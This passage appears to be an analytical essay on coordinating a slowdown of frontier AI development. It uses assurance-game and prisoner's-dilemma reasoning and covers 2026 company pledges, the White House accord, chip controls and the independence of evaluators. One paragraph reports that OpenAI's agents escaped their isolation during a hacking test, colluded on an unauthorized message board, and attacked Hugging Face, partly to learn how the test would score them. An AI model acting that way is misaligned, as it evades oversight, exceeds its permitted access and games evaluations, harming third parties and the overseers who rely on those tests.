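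A coalition could also change what is convenient for the others. A senator who privately fears superintelligence but won't say so might support limits on data centers if enough voters wanted them. Those limits could slow AI down whatever the voters' reasons were. But people who oppose a data center because of their electricity bills may drop their opposition if the company offers to pay the bills. Advisers who want AI development to stop would then need another way to persuade them.

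## Advice to stop if rivals also stop

Someone who can't persuade a company to stop alone can ask for a conditional commitment, a promise to stop if its rivals do too. This is much less risky for the company than stopping alone. If the rivals refuse, it keeps its customers, staff and place at the frontier. It also can't give a careless rival the lead, because it has to stop only if that rival does too.

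In the example of the careful and the careless company, an adviser asked both to stop. The careful one had a 20 percent chance of listening and the careless one 5 percent, and her advice raised the risk of disaster from 20 to 21.3 percent. If she instead asks each company to commit to stopping if the other does, neither stops alone. With the same chances of agreeing, the risk falls slightly, from 20 to 19.8 percent. Companies should also find this conditional commitment easier to make. If the chances rise to 60 and 30 percent, both companies agree 18 percent of the time, and the risk falls to 16.4 percent.

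The drawback is that a company can get credit for promising to stop even if it expects never to have to. It can do this by making the promise depend on a rival that is sure to refuse.

### When a promise is enough

Whether a promise changes anything depends on how much a company would gain by breaking it. Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, must each choose between slowing down and racing. In the table, the first number in each cell is how good the result is for Alpha, and the second is how good it is for Beta. The numbers are invented.

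| | Beta slows | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Alpha races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies do best if both slow down. But slowing alone is the worst result for a company, so Alpha will slow down only if it thinks Beta is more than 50 percent likely to do so too. A conditional commitment can give Alpha that confidence, and once both companies have made one, neither has a reason to break it. Grace's game, with its 50 percent chance of destruction, is also an assurance game.

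The prisoner's dilemma differs in one respect. A company that races while the other slows gets 5 instead of 3.

| | Beta slows | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Alpha races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alpha now does better by racing, whatever Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. So they both race and get 1 point each, although they could have had 4 each if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because Alpha would gain most by making it, waiting for Beta to slow down, and then racing. Someone has to penalize cheating. A penalty of slightly more than 1 point is enough if inspectors catch every cheat, but it has to be more than 2 points if they catch only half.

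The companies can also punish each other. Suppose the numbers are for one month and the agreement lasts a year, so that keeping it gives Alpha 48 points. If Alpha cheats from the start, and Beta notices after *k* months and goes back to racing, Alpha gets

5 × *k* + (12 − *k*)

which is more than 48 only if *k* is more than nine. So Beta doesn't need perfect inspectors. But this assumes that nobody wins the race in the meantime. If AI that improves itself could give Alpha an unbeatable lead within two months, Beta would have to notice much sooner.

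Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that no company could risk slowing down alone. That is true in both games. To tell which game the companies are in, we would need to know what each would do if its rivals slowed down, and nobody has seen rivals slow down. The answer probably differs between companies. A company would expect to gain little from racing alone if it thought reckless AI would kill its own staff, but a lot if it thought the danger was exaggerated.

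Verification therefore helps both to reassure a company that wants to slow down if others do and to catch one that would rather cheat. It is harder than watching what companies release, because a company can train a powerful model and use it privately for months.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers didn't act quickly. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. More than 30,000 people eventually did.

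The letter asked everybody to stop at once, but it gave companies no way to promise to stop on the condition that the others promised too. Fortune (2023) reports that when an interviewer asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, why he couldn't email his engineers to pause their work, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to pause without governments. His answer suited Google, but it also fairly described the position of a company with no assurance that its rivals would stop.

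No frontier company announced a pause during the six months. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so OpenAI may, for its own reasons, have done part of what the letter asked.

Musk registered an AI company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared and introduced it as xAI that July. Someone can consistently want everyone to pause and still build if others won't. But Musk's signature is weak evidence that he was willing to give anything up, even though he had been warning about AI for years. The letter covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, and his company had no model, so a pause would have held back OpenAI without restricting xAI until it caught up.

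### How the companies came to ask for a slower pace

In June 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, according to The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* By mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published proposals for regulating frontier AI, all within five weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that the US government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models during those weeks.

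The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed at the end of July. It says that industry and government may need "the option to buy time", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down. When the list of signatories reached 1,386 names, it included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

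John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. His reason fits the assurance game. If each company privately wants to slow down but doesn't know that the others do, all of them will race. A public list of names can prevent this by showing them that others agree, even if it commits nobody to anything.

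Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents from each other, but METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test would score them. Amodei writes that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group.

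OpenAI reacted on its own in August by slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model posed a critical cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. That same month, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

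Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30. Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but that the details needed working through. None of them said how much slower his company would go.

### What the companies promised alone and what depended on others

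Amodei's essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever anyone else did, but the other two steps need rivals and governments to cooperate.

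In his second essay, published at the end of November, Amodei proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader pacing of frontier AI development. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

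| Measure | Who has to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Each company alone | Anthropic began giving METR this access by October, and OpenAI has promised the same |
| A wait before using a new model for AI research | Anthropic alone | Anthropic promised 14 days, as an experiment |
| A delay in releasing new models | Anthropic alone | Six weeks, starting on 30 November |
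| Common limits on speed | Frontier companies, with government help | Amodei has proposed a law |
| A slower pace worldwide | The United States, China and others | The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

Anthropic will wait 14 days alone, but Amodei's plan for the whole industry has companies wait 60 to 90 days. The difference shows roughly how much Anthropic's willingness to wait depends on its rivals waiting too. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate us from the most dangerous stage. Six waits would total 12 weeks at 14 days each, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

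Häggström thinks the promise is hopelessly small. He had compared AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and had assumed Amodei wanted to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. Amodei still rejects that, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

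OpenAI's position is close to Anthropic's but less specific. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a September post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who supported working with other frontier companies with or without government help. He also wanted countries to agree on how to decide when companies should slow down or stop, and accepted that models might then improve more slowly. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

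An outsider would find it very hard to check whether OpenAI was doing what Altman described, because nobody can see how fast it would have gone otherwise. Anthropic has the same problem. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic might still have been restraining itself, though the finding looks bad beside Amodei's essay. AI now does much of the work, so without any restraint Anthropic might have been going three times as fast as a year earlier. A promise to wait 14 days is small, but an evaluator can check it.

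### What the US and Chinese governments did

President Trump responded with the White House accord of 29 September. It sets out four layers of control for each company: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding.

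None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Two weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had rejected a coordinated slowdown. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had said that the market already provided the right incentives and that no new laws were needed. Both signed the accord, which they are unlikely to have done if they thought it committed them to slowing down.

According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump. On the same day, OpenAI introduced products meant to make AI more independent, and the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' computers. Altman did say that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could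 make safety decisions with confidence. The delay may cost OpenAI money, although it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

The accord helps with verification because it asks every signatory to have an outside auditor. If all six companies let auditors see how they train their models, they would be better able to make promises to each other later. Someone who thinks the companies are in an assurance game should value this auditing more than someone who thinks they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the accord has no penalties.

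In September, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment", but by November that was less clearly true. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems. Later that month, an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Neither statement is an offer to slow down, and the hotline covers incidents that have already happened. But the two statements make it harder to say that China's leaders can't understand the danger.

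### Would China simply overtake?

The usual objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would catch up. Sacks and other investors made this objection on 12 September, and Amodei largely accepts it. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further.

If American companies are six months ahead, they can stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before Chinese companies catch up. Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones in late 2026, and Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". By his own rule, American companies with only a six-month lead can't safely gain that much time unless China slows down too, so agreement with China can't be an optional last step.

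Amodei's reply is to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass, and agrees with him that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Since 19 November, the US government has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects to take twice as long between major releases if it loses access to these chips entirely.

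Restricting China's access to chips could give American companies more room to slow down, but it might make China less willing to join them. If the United States restricts chips and then proposes a slower pace, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it is trying to stay ahead. They might be more willing to listen if inspectors could show them that American companies had slowed down.

The objection that Chinese companies would overtake American ones applies to restraint by American companies alone and to an agreement nobody can verify. A promise that takes effect only when Chinese companies make the same promise doesn't let them overtake anyone, provided inspectors can catch cheating. Ilya Sutskever signed the July statement with much the same reservation, writing that pacing works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

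### Should the leading companies decide the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead.

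The details of the plan partly answer this. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law had the same limit, a company that was behind could continue without waiting until it caught up, so the leader would give up more than anyone else. A broad agreement among the leaders would be more worrying, because rivals who are allowed to agree to hold back their products can also protect their profits. That is one reason competition law restricts such agreements, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

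Anthropic has also given its critics some reason for suspicion. A draft bill it had written leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. But in his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening the rules that let people sue AI companies for harm. An established company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to take either position.

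Another difficulty is that the companies choose their evaluators and can dismiss them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

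Funding is a problem with other evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) found doubts about both the science of evaluation and its independence.

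These are good reasons not to treat evaluators as regulators, but evaluators can still report whether a company keeps its promises. METR will publish its assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which has no reason to go easy on AI companies. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken its 14-day promise, Anthropic could end the arrangement, but its rivals would still know about the breach. That may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also needs the power to punish the company.

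Other executives have suggested ways to make evaluators less dependent on the company they evaluate. Hassabis wants a standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, probably with funding from the whole industry. Musk thinks competitors should get a week or two to examine each other's new models. Competitors would look hard for faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants universities and other countries involved, so that a handful of companies can't control the process.

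All of this may matter less than whether anyone believes the companies. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, argues that few people trust either the industry or the safety advocates from within it. A conditional commitment depends on trust more than most promises do, because a company that breaks it can always blame its rivals.

### Sacks dares them to slow down

Late on 12 September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

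In an assurance game, a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down will still race if it expects the others to race. We would expect both sincere and insincere companies to refuse to slow down alone, so a refusal of Sacks's dare is weaker evidence of insincerity than he thinks. His own argument about China also implies that slowing down alone would be a mistake.

But he is right that the companies can do some things without anybody's permission, and it would count against them if they did none. A sincere company should at least take steps that require little sacrifice or that make it easier for others to follow. Anthropic's evaluators are a good example, because they let rivals check its promises. Its six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release and paused much of its development for two weeks in August. Together these steps amount to something,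 but much less than the essays might lead a reader to expect.

The six-week delay may also show whether OpenAI and Google prefer slowing down together with Anthropic to racing ahead. If they hold back comparable models while Anthropic waits, that would be some sign that they do. If they hurry to take Anthropic's customers, Anthropic will find it harder to justify a longer delay next time.

### What changed the companies' minds

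Warnings alone clearly didn't bring this about, because in 2023 the companies heard much the same advice, partly from the same people, and carried on. Amodei says that advice made little sense at the time, and that he changed course because of AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack can't have started the change, though. Clark was already talking about the missing brake in June, and the three chief executives began publishing their proposals that month. The July statement is about automated AI research and doesn't mention the attack. It seems more likely that the companies were alarmed by what their models could do, and that the attack then made it easier to explain the danger and harder to delay a response.

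Politics probably affected the timing. When Berkowitz wrote, the midterm elections were 51 days away and legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Companies in that position might well endorse a slower pace even if they had never worried about extinction.

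But Zuckerberg and Huang, who faced the same attack and the same election, both opposed a coordinated slowdown. Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all been talking about the dangers of advanced AI, or working on them, since 2016 or earlier, while Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears hysterical. This suggests that the earlier warnings influenced how people interpreted the attack.

Commercial position could also explain some of this pattern. Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders, and Huang sells chips to nearly everyone, so both had a lot to lose from a slowdown. But Musk's company wasn't leading either, and he was the first to agree with Amodei. With so few executives to compare, it is hard to tell how much their positions reflected their beliefs and how much their commercial interests.

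The years of warnings also left the companies with practical tools. OpenAI slowed Astra because of a danger threshold it had set in advance, and Anthropic could invite METR in because people worried about AI had already built an organization to test models. Without that work, executives frightened by the attack might still have called for a slower pace, but they would have known less about how to begin.
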